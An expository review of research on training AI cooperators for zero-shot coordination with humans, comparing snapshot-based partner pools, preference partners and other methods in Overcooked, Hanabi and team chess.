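The Fictitious Co-Play cooperator never put an onion in a pot with any of the four partners. Paired with a partner that only served, it sometimes fetched a dish and then did nothing useful, so both cooks waited and neither made soup. The cooperator trained with CoMeDi's incompatible partners had the opposite bias. It put 10 to 13 onions a game in the pot for the partners that served, but delivered only about two soups when the partner did the cooking. The PopGen cooperator changed roles depending on its partner, delivering about eight soups a game with the partner that loaded and started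 the pot and adding about five onions when the partner only served.

The first two rows amount to a new version of the ablation by Strouse and colleagues, since the pools differ only in whether they include snapshots. Snapshots didn't help here. The average over the four partners was 63 without them and 41 with them, though results varied widely between runs, and snapshots made no clear difference in the other three games that Teiletche and colleagues tested. The researchers' explanation is that snapshots of one run all behave in the same general way and differ only in skill. Most of the self-play partners mainly carried onions, so the cooperator rarely had to carry any itself.

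But these pools were poor examples of the method. There were only four training runs, and when the self-play agents from five repetitions of the experiment played with copies of themselves, almost none of their actions were deliveries. Snapshots can't supply a range from beginner to expert if the final agent hasn't learned to serve soup. The test also suits PopGen, whose descriptions are likely to include cooks with one favourite job.

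In a simpler game, where two players have to meet at one of four landmarks, the apparent lack of variety is easier to explain. Teiletche and colleagues report that four self-play agents covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. Four agents that each chose a landmark at random would cover

$$4\left(1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4\right)\approx 2.7$$

so duplicates are what one would expect by chance. With 32 seeds, random choice would almost certainly cover all four. More seeds can therefore solve the landmark problem, where all choices are equally good, but probably not the tomato problem, where training favours one of them.

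### Do varied preferences resemble people?

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests cooperators with partners that have preferences. These partners receive the ordinary game reward plus bonuses or penalties for a limited number of events, which discourages sabotage and very strange behaviour. The researchers then look for partners that call for different responses. For example, a cook who loads onions and one who loads onions and then wanders about behave differently, but both need someone else to do the serving.

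To measure this, they train a best response to each partner and count the events in its play. If the counts for partner $i$'s best response form a list $\theta_i$, they favour sets of partners for which

$$\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$$

is large. For two lists of length 1, this equals $1-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2$, which is zero when both partners call for the same response. The test set also includes an earlier snapshot of each chosen partner, taken when it scored about half as much with its best response.

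Each cooperator's score is then its reward with a partner divided by the reward of that partner's best response. Without this step, a partner that can hardly cook would lower every cooperator's average, however well the cooperator worked with it.

The chosen preference partners behaved in more varied ways than human proxies or self-play agents. Testing five training methods with them also gave a similar ranking to testing with people. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order, was 0.9 in Coordination Ring, the same as for the human proxy, and 1.0 in Counter Circuit, where the proxy reached 0.6. Self-play test partners reached 0.7 and 0.1. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only five methods in two kitchens, and swapping two neighbouring methods changes the correlation by 0.1.

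Snapshots did fairly well in the human ranking, where Fictitious Co-Play came second in both kitchens. Hidden-utility self-play came first in Counter Circuit but third in Coordination Ring. In a football game with three cooperating players, tested only with artificial partners, the two methods reached 78 and 80 percent of the best-response score, a difference well within the margin of error.

Wang and colleagues found a weakness that fits the worry about snapshots better. When they split the test partners at the median self-play score, cooperators fell further short of the best response with the stronger half. Enlarging the training pool also helped less with that half. They suggest that current methods do not produce enough varied experts. More snapshots from the same runs would not fix that, because they mostly add weaker players.

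*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* cites this work for the claim that preference partners resemble human teams more closely than other pools do. This claim goes somewhat further than the evidence above, which compares the partners' behaviour with other agents' and connects it to people only through the ranking of methods.

The paper's own method, TALENTS, trains 12 partners with preferences such as boiling rice or washing dishes, and keeps three snapshots of each. It uses equally large pools from Fictitious Co-Play and maximum entropy training as well. A model learns to summarise the partners' styles from recorded games, and the researchers group similar summaries into clusters. During a game, the cooperator gives each of the $K$ clusters a weight $w_c$. After each action by the partner, the weight becomes

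$$w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\,\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\,\eta}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that cluster $c$ gave to that action, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights react. The cooperator then acts as suits the cluster with the largest weight.

The last term lets the agent revise its estimate of the partner's style. Suppose there are four clusters, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 1. No weight can fall below 0.025, so if the partner changes style and each new action is twice as likely under the right cluster, that cluster has the largest weight after about six actions. Without the term, 100 earlier actions that favored another cluster would take another 100 to cancel. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without the term kept playing as if the old partner were still there and earned noticeably less.

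Human participants scored higher with TALENTS than with a plain best response to a partner pool, and they rated it more fluent and trustworthy. This supports tracking the partner's style during play. But the study compared cooperators rather than pools, so it does not show that preference partners were the best source of those styles.

### Signals in Hanabi

In Overcooked, a cook who doesn't understand a partner can watch what it does and do whatever work is left. Misunderstandings are harder to make up for in Hanabi, because players can't see their own cards and depend on others for information about them. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies every card of one colour or number in another player's hand and uses one of eight tokens, which discards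 can restore. The third wrong play ends the game with a score of zero.

Good players agree on extra meanings for hints because there are too few hints to describe every card fully. One group might take "this card is red" to mean "play it now", while another might take it to mean "don't throw it away". In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected over 147,000 games between people from a website whose players follow a written set of such conventions. In the two-player games, people knew on average less than one of the two facts (colour and number) about each card they played, so they had to infer the rest.

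Practice with weak partners doesn't teach those inferences. An untrained snapshot gives hints at random, so a cooperator can learn nothing from them beyond their literal content. A half-trained snapshot probably uses the same code as the finished agent, but less reliably. Several snapshots of one run therefore offer practice with one private code at several levels of reliability, and a group of people may have worked out a code that doesn't resemble it.

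Dizdarević and colleagues included Fictitious Co-Play in their benchmark, with four snapshots from each of 36 self-play runs. The test partners were human proxies, which the researchers first trained to imitate the recorded players and then improved by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from human play. The table gives average scores out of 25 over 1,000 games, or over 100 games for the language model.

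| Method | Two players | Three players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a behavioural clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Language model told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Language model not told them | 5.43 | 14.38 |
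| Behavioural clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Fictitious Co-Play ranked third of nine with two players and sixth of eight with three. It beat plain self-play both times, so training with the pool helped, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of snapshots from the effect of seeds. Its median score in the three-player game was only 6, which suggests that many games went badly.

Off-belief learning, the best method with two players, also uses no human data. It trains agents to avoid arbitrary codes and rely on what actions reveal, rather than practise with many codes. With two players, even a little human data helped more than the 144 snapshots. An agent that practised with the clone scored 5 points more than Fictitious Co-Play, although the clone had learned from fewer than 2,000 public games and played terribly. That advantage almost disappeared with three players.

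Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that population methods may not be robust in games with hidden information. They trained the Fictitious Co-Play cooperator only once, so its exact rank is uncertain, but it scored 7 points less than off-belief learning. The proxies all learned from one community's conventions, and the methods might rank differently with people who have other habits.

People also find unfamiliar signals difficult. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), players with over 500 hours of Hanabi did worse with a varied group of strangers than two AI agents did. With fellow experts, these players did clearly better than the agents, although there were few games in each group. Skill at the game seems to carry over best to partners who share one's conventions.

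### Adding preferences to a snapshot pool

These results don't justify leaving snapshots out. Snapshots make up half of the hidden-utility pool, TALENTS keeps three per partner, and ZSC-Eval adds them to its tests. A snapshot has the same goal as the training run it came from, so an early snapshot of an agent trained to cook tomatoes would also cook tomatoes, but clumsily. TALENTS includes partners like this, but hidden-utility self-play doesn't, because it keeps only the finished versions of agents with preferences. Neither paper measures how much these partners add.

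Modeling preferences takes more design work than using snapshots, because someone has to choose which events partners may like or dislike. PopGen uses a language model for much of that work. In Hanabi, snapshots lack the conventions that humans use to communicate. A designer could add agents trained to imitate recorded players to the pool, but training would then require human data.

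## Do snapshots play like less skilled people?

Strouse and colleagues wrote that snapshots from different stages of training "simulate different skill levels". If a partly trained agent resembles a less skilled person, the cooperator has already practised with a partner like the human one, which would be the simplest explanation for its success. But resemblance could mean earning the same average score, making similar kinds of mistakes, or choosing the same action in the same situation.

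Equal scores imply little about the other two. Suppose two cooks each deliver five soups a game. One knows the recipe but stops to think before every step, and so needs a patient partner. The other never stops but often carries onions to the wrong place, and needs a partner who will clear up. In Fictitious Co-Play, the "half" used to choose snapshots means half of the agent's own final reward, so the snapshots aren't even chosen to match people's scores.

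### Chess engines from earlier in training

The best direct test comes from chess. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether weakened engines choose the same moves as weaker human players. One of the engines was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns by self-play. They weakened it by using snapshots from earlier in its training.

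The human moves came from Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is about 1525. The researchers made nine test sets of 10,000 games each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band. They dropped each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band. In each position, they checked whether the engine's move matched the person's.

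If snapshots resembled people of matching skill, each would predict the moves of one band best and do worse with players above and below it. The researchers also trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict human moves, each on 12 million games by players in a single band. The last column of the table shows how often each model chose the same move as the Maia network for the 1100 band.

| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band | Agreement with the 1100 Maia |
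| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% | 32% |
| Leela 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% | 39% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% | 48% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% | 54% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% | 57% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% | |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% | 79% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% | 74% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% | 69% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% | 65% |

Leela's numbers are internal ratings that can't be compared with the human ones. Each version's accuracy was nearly the same in every rating band. Leela 2700, for example, matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weak versions predicted the weakest players best and the strongest version predicted the strongest players best, as the resemblance theory predicts, but the differences were tiny. The Maia networks each had a clear peak in accuracy within 200 points of the band they had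 learned from.

More training also made Leela better at predicting the weakest players in the test. In the 1100 band, the three earliest versions in the table matched 26, 31 and 37 percent of moves, and Leela 2700 matched 40 percent. Similarly, the Maia network for 1100-rated players chose the same move as the strongest Leela in 57 percent of positions and the same move as the weakest in 32 percent.

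People and self-play agents seem to be weak in different ways. The Maia networks for 1100 and 1900 players agreed in 65 percent of positions, while Leela 1000 and Leela 3200 agreed in 28 percent. A weaker person apparently plays many of the same moves as a stronger one and makes mistakes in the rest, whereas an early snapshot chooses a different move from a later one in most positions. The Maia figure overstates how alike people are, because each network predicts the most likely move at its level and so leaves out many individual errors.

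Like the snapshots, the conventional chess engine Stockfish imitated weaker players poorly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited how many moves ahead it could search, and every version they tested, however weak, matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players.

### Mistakes that people share

The same study gives some evidence on kinds of mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, but nearly every Maia network predicted blunders more accurately than every version of Leela did.

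Human blunders depend partly on the position. A network predicted from the board alone, with 68 percent accuracy, whether the next move would be a blunder, on a test set where guessing would score 50. With the players' ratings, the clock and similar information, it reached 72 percent. For common positions, another network predicted with 77 percent accuracy whether more than a tenth of the people who had faced the position had blundered. Some positions lead people in general to blunder, and a snapshot would have to blunder in the same positions to make human mistakes.

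### Later chess models

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of Leela again, on players grouped by rating. All three versions matched about 40 percent of moves by players rated up to 1600, 44 percent by those rated from there up to 2000, and 47 to 49 percent by players above that. So even the weakest version predicted the strongest players best. By contrast, Maia 1100's match rate fell from 51 percent in the lowest group to 46 percent in the highest.

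This supports the finding that no snapshot corresponds to a particular level of human skill. It casts doubt on the other pattern, that later snapshots predict people better, because the weakest version here was slightly more accurate than the strongest in all three groups. The two studies may have used different versions of Leela with similar ratings.

Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Changing the rating of the player to move changed its predicted move in at most 22 percent of positions, which again suggests that people of quite different skill have much in common. Its predictions also change more smoothly with rating. In 27 percent of positions, the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1 percent for the original networks.

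A third model shows that matching people's strength is separate from matching their moves. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained Allie on 91 million human games. It matched 55.7 percent of human moves, compared with 51.6 percent for Maia. They had versions of Allie, along with Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people, adjusting the model to each opponent's rating. Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 127 rating points without search, and by 49 points with a search that ran longer in positions where a person would think longer. The search barely changed the share of human moves Allie matched, which rose from 55.7 to 55.9 percent.

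Allie also learned to predict how long people think and when they resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, and it resigned in 86 percent of the positions where the person had resigned. One opponent praised it for making "human mistakes", unlike the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish at its lowest level. Such comments are weak evidence because the players knew they were facing a program, but they do describe how playing badly differs from playing like a beginner.

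### How far the chess results carry over

Leela normally searches through possible continuations before it moves, and the cooks in a Fictitious Co-Play pool don't, which could affect the comparison between them. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points. So some of the gap between Leela and Maia may come from search rather than from training on different games.

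An Overcooked player also has only six actions and often has one obvious thing to do, such as taking the third onion to the pot. A half-trained Overcooked agent may therefore agree with a person more often than a half-trained chess engine does. Most importantly, predicting moves is different from cooperating. An error in chess helps the opponent, so these studies had no reason to measure how another player should respond to a weak one.

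### The order in which skills appear

People and self-play agents might still learn things in the same order, even if they play differently along the way. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined snapshots from throughout a million-step training run. For each snapshot, they fitted a simple formula that predicted the network's evaluation of a position from ideas chess players use, such as piece value, king safety and mobility. The weight on each idea shows roughly how much it affected the network's evaluations at that stage.

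Material, meaning the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter first, at about 16,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues note that human beginners also learn it first. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter from about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the network's piece values were close to those in chess books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, described a similar sequence after looking at 100 games between each pair of successive snapshots, before he had seen the measurements. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued material crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the one from 32,000 steps had largely fixed this. He thought the version from 64,000 steps handled king safety better, and the one from 128,000 could tell which attacks would work. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how the corner openings favoured by AlphaGo Zero, another self-play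 program, improved during training in a way that reminded Go players of discovering these sequences themselves.

The resemblance doesn't extend to opening moves. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability and then narrowed its choice, while recorded human play became more varied. The entropy of the first move, which is 4.32 bits when all 20 are equally likely, fell to about 3 bits or slightly less in AlphaZero's training runs. In games between people, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. This compares one program with centuries of chess culture, not with individual learners, and only 135 recorded games date from before 1800. Even so, people don't start from random play, because they copy others and know what they are trying to do.

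That difference is probably larger in Overcooked. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, even the weakest participants had seen the whole recipe in the tutorial before meeting a partner, so their remaining problems would mostly have been speed, steering and dividing the work. An untrained agent hasn't learned that onions go in pots, and a half-trained one may have learned only part of the recipe.

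### Standing still in Overcooked

Strouse and colleagues give one reason to think snapshots behave like people. They measured the share of each game that players spent moving, and found that people "rarely move". Partners in self-play and population play seldom behave this way, so agents trained with them get little practice with someone who stays put. The researchers say the Fictitious Co-Play pool does include partners who stay put, as does training with a behavioural clone.

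This is plausible, but their movement figures are for the people and the agents they played with, not for the snapshots in the pool. It is also unclear which snapshots would stand still. If an untrained network gives its six actions about equal probability, it tries to move in two thirds of all steps. The chance that it makes no attempt to move for five steps in a row, or one second of the human games, is then

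$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^5\approx 0.4\%$$

Such a cook would wander or jitter, bump into counters, and rarely stand and wait. A random network may instead favour one action in a given situation, and so could press against the same wall for a long time, which looks to a partner much like standing still. A half-trained agent might stop, for example, because it has not learned what to do with a dish. Without measurements, one can only guess how common any of this was.

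People also stop for different reasons than the agents do. The games ran at five steps a second, so a person who pressed two keys a second would do nothing in 60 percent of the steps, even while playing sensibly. People may also have paused to think, wait for a soup or let their partner pass. They saw the whole kitchen from above, whereas the agents saw only the seven by seven cells around themselves, so people and agents probably overlooked different things.

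The full cooperator moved about 35 percent of the time overall, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it collided with people less. In kitchens with two pots, they also measured how strongly each player preferred one pot, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. The full cooperator scored 0.11, close to people's 0.14, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

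These similarities concern the cooperator, not its practice partners. A cooperator can learn a human-like habit that none of its partners has. For example, it may learn to use both pots, even if no partner does, because some partners block the left one and others block the right.

### Predicting what a person does next

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, come closer to comparing partners with people in Overcooked. They tested how well several models predicted each player's next action in Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing in three kitchens. Two of the models did no better than random guessing: a fully trained self-play agent and a standard model that treats people as aiming for a high score but making independent errors at each step.

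Their own model assumes that people are consistent. Instead of drawing a fresh error at every step, it draws a whole policy $\pi$ at the start, with probability

$$p(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and a larger $\beta$ favours better policies. Suppose half of all people always walk round an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The standard model gives each direction a 50 percent chance every time. The new model gives 50 percent only the first time, and then expects the person to go the same way again.

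This model learned from policies it generated itself, without recordings of people. After watching a player for less than three minutes, it predicted their actions nearly as well as a behavioural clone did. People in the recordings often repeated the same poor action when they returned to the same situation, so human errors in Overcooked are partly habits, which the model could pick up. A half-trained snapshot also repeats its mistakes because it is a fixed policy, but this experiment does not show that it has the same habits as a person.

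The poor result for the finished agent is less damning than it sounds, because of how Laidlaw and Dragan scored predictions. They used cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. Guessing evenly among six actions scores $\ln 6$, or 1.79, and lower is better. Suppose a finished agent is almost certain of the right action in three quarters of the steps, but gives the person's action a probability of only 0.001 in the rest. Its score is

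$$0.25\times(-\ln 0.001)\approx 1.73$$

which is almost as bad as guessing, although it predicts most actions correctly. An early snapshot might do better on this measure just because it is less certain of everything.

One could use the same recordings to measure how closely a whole pool of snapshots resembles people. All partners in the pool would start with equal weights, which would be updated after each human action, much as TALENTS does with its clusters of styles. The weighted average of the partners' policies would then predict the person's next action. If snapshots capture human weaknesses, a pool that includes half-trained ones should predict people better than a pool of finished partners. A fair comparison would also include finished partners with random errors added, to check that the gain doesn't come from uncertainty alone. A useful second test would be to compare the division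 of work, as Yu and colleagues did for human proxies and people by looking at who loads the pots and who delivers.

### Does the method need human-like partners?

The evidence supports only a loose resemblance between snapshots and less skilled people. Like beginners, snapshots play worse than experts, and in chess they acquire some basic ideas in a familiar order. But the chess tests count against the stronger claim that a snapshot chooses the same moves as a person of equal strength. It is not yet known whether snapshots make human kinds of mistakes in Overcooked.

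The method could work even if snapshots don't closely resemble less skilled people, because the cooperator needs only to respond well to its partner, not predict every step. If the pot is empty because a person has stopped to read the screen or because a partially trained agent has wandered off, the cooperator should fetch an onion in either case. The untrained agents in the original pool play little like people who have finished a tutorial, yet the cooperator did well with people.

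More human-like partners may help anyway. Laidlaw and Dragan trained cooperators with partners drawn from their model and tested them with a human proxy. These cooperators consistently scored higher than those trained with the standard model's partners, which made independent errors, and came close to those trained with a behavioural clone. This is some evidence that not just any erratic partner would do. But the better partners were also more varied than the standard model's single noisy policy, so the gain may come from variety rather than resemblance to humans. Earlier human studies disagree about whether practice with a clone beats practice with snapshots, which would be surprising if resemblance mattered most.

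Resemblance matters more when the right response depends on why the partner did something. An untrained agent standing beside a full pot will probably never serve the soup, so the cooperator learns to fetch a dish and serve the soup alone. A person standing there may be holding a dish and waiting for the last few seconds of cooking. The cooperator can see the dish, but it can't see whether a person with empty hands is about to fetch one, and it may underestimate that chance after practicing with snapshots.

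## What the cooperator learns from weak partners

Practice with snapshots can help even if they play little like people, as long as the cooperator learns something that carries over to human partners. There are three likely ways for this to happen. Weak partners put the cooperator in more situations than experts do. They leave jobs undone, so it has to learn to do those jobs itself. And because their skill varies, the cooperator may learn to judge how good a partner is and adjust.

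### A worked example

An example with invented scores shows when weak partners are worth having. Suppose a partner fills the pot with probability $p$ whenever it needs filling. The cooperator can be a specialist, which only serves soup, or a generalist, which also carries onions when the pot is empty. The specialist earns $10p$ points a game, because it has nothing to serve unless the partner fills the pot. The generalist earns $4+4p$ points.

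| Partner | $p$ | Specialist | Generalist | Better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Half-trained | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 6.67 |

If the pool contains only experts, training produces a specialist, which earns nothing with a partner who never fills the pot. If the pool contains all three kinds of partner in equal numbers, the generalist averages 6 and the specialist 5. A cooperator that can tell its partners apart averages 6.67, because it specialises with experts and does both jobs with everyone else.

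A cooperator that can't tell its partners apart gains nothing from the range of skill. Both scores rise in a straight line with $p$, so only the average $p$ matters:

$$\mathbb{E}[10p]=10\,\mathbb{E}[p],\qquad \mathbb{E}[4+4p]=4+4\,\mathbb{E}[p]$$

A pool in which every partner fills the pot half the time would produce the same generalist, with the same average score of 6. A range of partners therefore helps only if the cooperator can adapt to each partner.

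The cooperator needs little information to adapt. Suppose it sees whether its partner fills the pot once, then chooses a role. If the partner fills the pot, the partner can't be the untrained one and is twice as likely to be the expert as the half-trained one. The average $p$ is then 5/6, and the specialist earns 8.33. If the partner doesn't fill it, the average $p$ is 1/6, and the generalist earns 4.67. Each case comes up half the time, so the cooperator averages 6.5 and gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing its partner perfectly.

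Perfect knowledge of the partner's skill helps only in games with experts, where the cooperator earns 10 instead of 8. In this example, weak partners teach the cooperator to help, and judging a partner's skill lets it avoid unnecessary work when the partner is good.

### More situations

The worked example assumes that the cooperator always knows how to do both jobs. A real agent may fail just because it has never seen the kitchen in a certain state. Gessler and colleagues built a guessing game in which this lack of experience is the only difficulty. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is even for one animal and odd for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

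The players don't need to agree on anything, yet agents from separate self-play runs failed when paired, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an unskilled Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice, because the random presses had lit all the bulbs.

Something similar seems to happen in Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues played with some existing agents in the Cramped Room layout and found that leaving plates on several counters could get an agent stuck. It might stand in a corner, or keep picking up an onion and putting it down again. Practice with a half-trained cook would expose an agent to this kind of clutter.

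Such failures led the researchers to start self-play from new situations, which raised cross-play scores. They saved every tenth step of games between separately trained agents, started the practice games from those points, and repeated the process ten times during training. Part of the gain came from better cooking, since the agents' scores with copies of themselves also rose, from 214 to 269 in Coordination Ring. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring it fell only from 118 to 71, and conventions may account for much of the remaining gap.

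*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* reports a similar benefit from varying the kitchen. Its agents learned by self-play in kitchens from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ different ones. The effect is clearer in a simpler game, where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares, so they can divide the squares in two equally good ways. A Fictitious Co-Play cooperator learned to adapt to its partner's choice, but failed when the researchers moved the squares. Agents trained by self-play on random arrangements had never seen the original arrangement, but scored 0.931 on it with partners they had not trained with. A perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

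In Overcooked games with people, the self-play agents trained this way also outscored agents trained with partner pools, and people rated them above the agents from all the other methods. So weak partners aren't necessary for good cooperation with people. But varied surroundings don't always replace varied partners, as Zhang and colleagues found in their game with two goals.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create weak partners on purpose. While a partner trains, it loses points for coming close to certain states of the game. If $\tilde{S}$ is the set of states it should avoid, its reward after reaching state $s'$ is

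$$R-\alpha\sum_{\tilde{s}\in\tilde{S}}\frac{1}{\lVert s'-\tilde{s}\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to do the task, so it learns a roundabout way of doing it. This gives it a specific and lasting weakness, unlike an untrained agent, which is bad at everything. The cooperator practises half the time with such partners and half the time with copies of itself.

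If the forbidden state is one that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, the partner becomes useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much return each state costs when a partner avoids it, $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, and choose states with probability

$$P(\tilde{s})\propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde{s})}$$

During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1. By the end, a state that scores 3 points worse than another comes up only 5 percent as often, so the useless partners nearly disappear. Fictitious Co-Play, by contrast, uses untrained partners for a third of its practice throughout training.

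Kang and colleagues tested state blocking in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. All six methods scored over 940 with copies of themselves. With strangers, state blocking scored 957, Fictitious Co-Play 236, and the other four methods less than 150. Training with snapshots and different seeds helped a little here, and training with deliberately weakened partners helped far more. State blocking was tuned separately for each environment, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

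The result doesn't isolate the benefit of extra situations, though, because a partner that avoids the upper left goal creates an unfamiliar situation and also leaves that goal for another agent to cover.

In OvercookedV2, training on extra situations is often not enough. The cooks see only what is near them, there are several recipes, and only a cook near the recipe sign knows which soup to make. In some kitchens, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe. In others, the cooks learn only from whether a delivery succeeded, or have to watch what their partner puts in the pot. The table shows average cross-play scores, which can be negative because delivering the wrong soup loses points.

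| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play with extra starting situations | Fictitious Co-Play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe button, simple | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Recipe button, ring | −12 | −16 | 6 |
| Delivery feedback, simple | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| Delivery feedback, wide | −30 | −12 | 23 |
| Watching the partner, simple | 36 | 112 | 1 |
| Watching the partner, wide | 40 | 60 | 13 |

Extra starting situations raised the average in five of the six kitchens, but in four of them the agents still lost points. The Fictitious Co-Play cooperators did better in those four and worst in the other two. They scored only 22 to 95 even with copies of themselves, so they may have avoided negative scores partly by delivering less. Their pool also had only eight training runs. Neither method reliably taught agents to find out from a stranger which soup to make.

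### Doing the jobs a partner leaves undone

The clearest evidence that snapshots teach a cooperator to do more of the work comes from an ablation by Strouse and colleagues. The cooperator trained without snapshots delivered very little when paired with untrained partners. But few people leave as much undone as an untrained partner does, so this test shows little about how often doing more of the work matters with people.

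In games with people, the full cooperator used the two pots nearly equally. This is some evidence that it goes wherever there is work to do, but a cook that alternated between the pots and ignored its partner would also use them equally. One could distinguish the two by checking whether the cooperator turned to a pot more often when the person neglected it.

One participant in the same study liked a different kind of partner, one that seemed to pick a role and stick to it, such as filling the pot while the participant served. The participant found this the most efficient way to work. The partner may have been a specialist that the participant adapted to, or it may have chosen its role by watching the participant. Either way, a competent person doesn't always need a partner who will do everything.

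A weak partner also has to leave undone the jobs the cooperator needs to practice. Most partners in Teiletche and colleagues' small pool carried onions, so the cooperator got little practice at carrying them.

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied weak teammates in chess. Each side has a strong player and a weak one, and before every move a coin flip decides which of them plays. They can't consult each other. The weak player on both sides was Maia 1100, which imitates people rated 1100. On one side, the strong player was Leela, which in this set-up played at a rating of about 3050. On the other, it was one of three agents built to suit a weak teammate:

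- The attuned agent is a version of Leela trained further on 10,000 games in this format.
- The tree agent searches ahead using Maia's own judgement of moves and positions.
- The expector looks two turns ahead, averages over who might play them, and picks the move with the best chance of winning.

| Strong player | Team's score against Leela's team | Score alone against Leela |
| --- | --- | --- |
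| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 0% |

A draw counts as half a win. All three agents were much weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, yet their teams beat Leela's team. A team of two Maias lost almost every game, so being weak wasn't enough to make an agent a good teammate. In the expector's games, its moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move compared with 1.16. But they left its Maia better off than Leela's Maia, which lost 4.21 points per move compared with 3.37 for the expector's.

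Part of that difference came from confusing the opposing Maia, which an agent can't do in a game without opponents. Hamade and colleagues built a version of the expector that only set traps for the opposing Maia, which scored 62.5 percent, and another that only tried to help its own Maia, which scored 57.0 percent. Only the second result is evidence about cooperation, but it does show that helping a weak teammate can be worth some loss of strength.

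The attuned agent is the most like a cooperator trained with snapshots of the three, because it learned by reinforcement from games with a weak teammate. It gained the least, and the researchers found no sign that its moves helped its Maia on the next turn. Its advantage came from trapping the opposing Maia and from slower effects on how the game developed. These results show that an agent can be good with weak partners without being strong alone, but leave open whether practice with such partners teaches it to help them.

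The agents also depended on the kind of weak partner they were built for. Hamade and colleagues paired agents built for Maia 1100 with Maia 1900, which imitates stronger players, and agents built for Maia 1900 with Maia 1100. They also used a weakened version of Stockfish that plays about as well as Maia 1100 but chooses very different moves.

| Built for | Teammate | Tree agent | Expector | Attuned agent |
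| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1100 | 56.5% | 66.5% | 55.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | 41.5% | 53.0% | 51.5% |
| Maia 1900 | Maia 1100 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Weakened Stockfish | Not tested | 44.0% | 44.0% |

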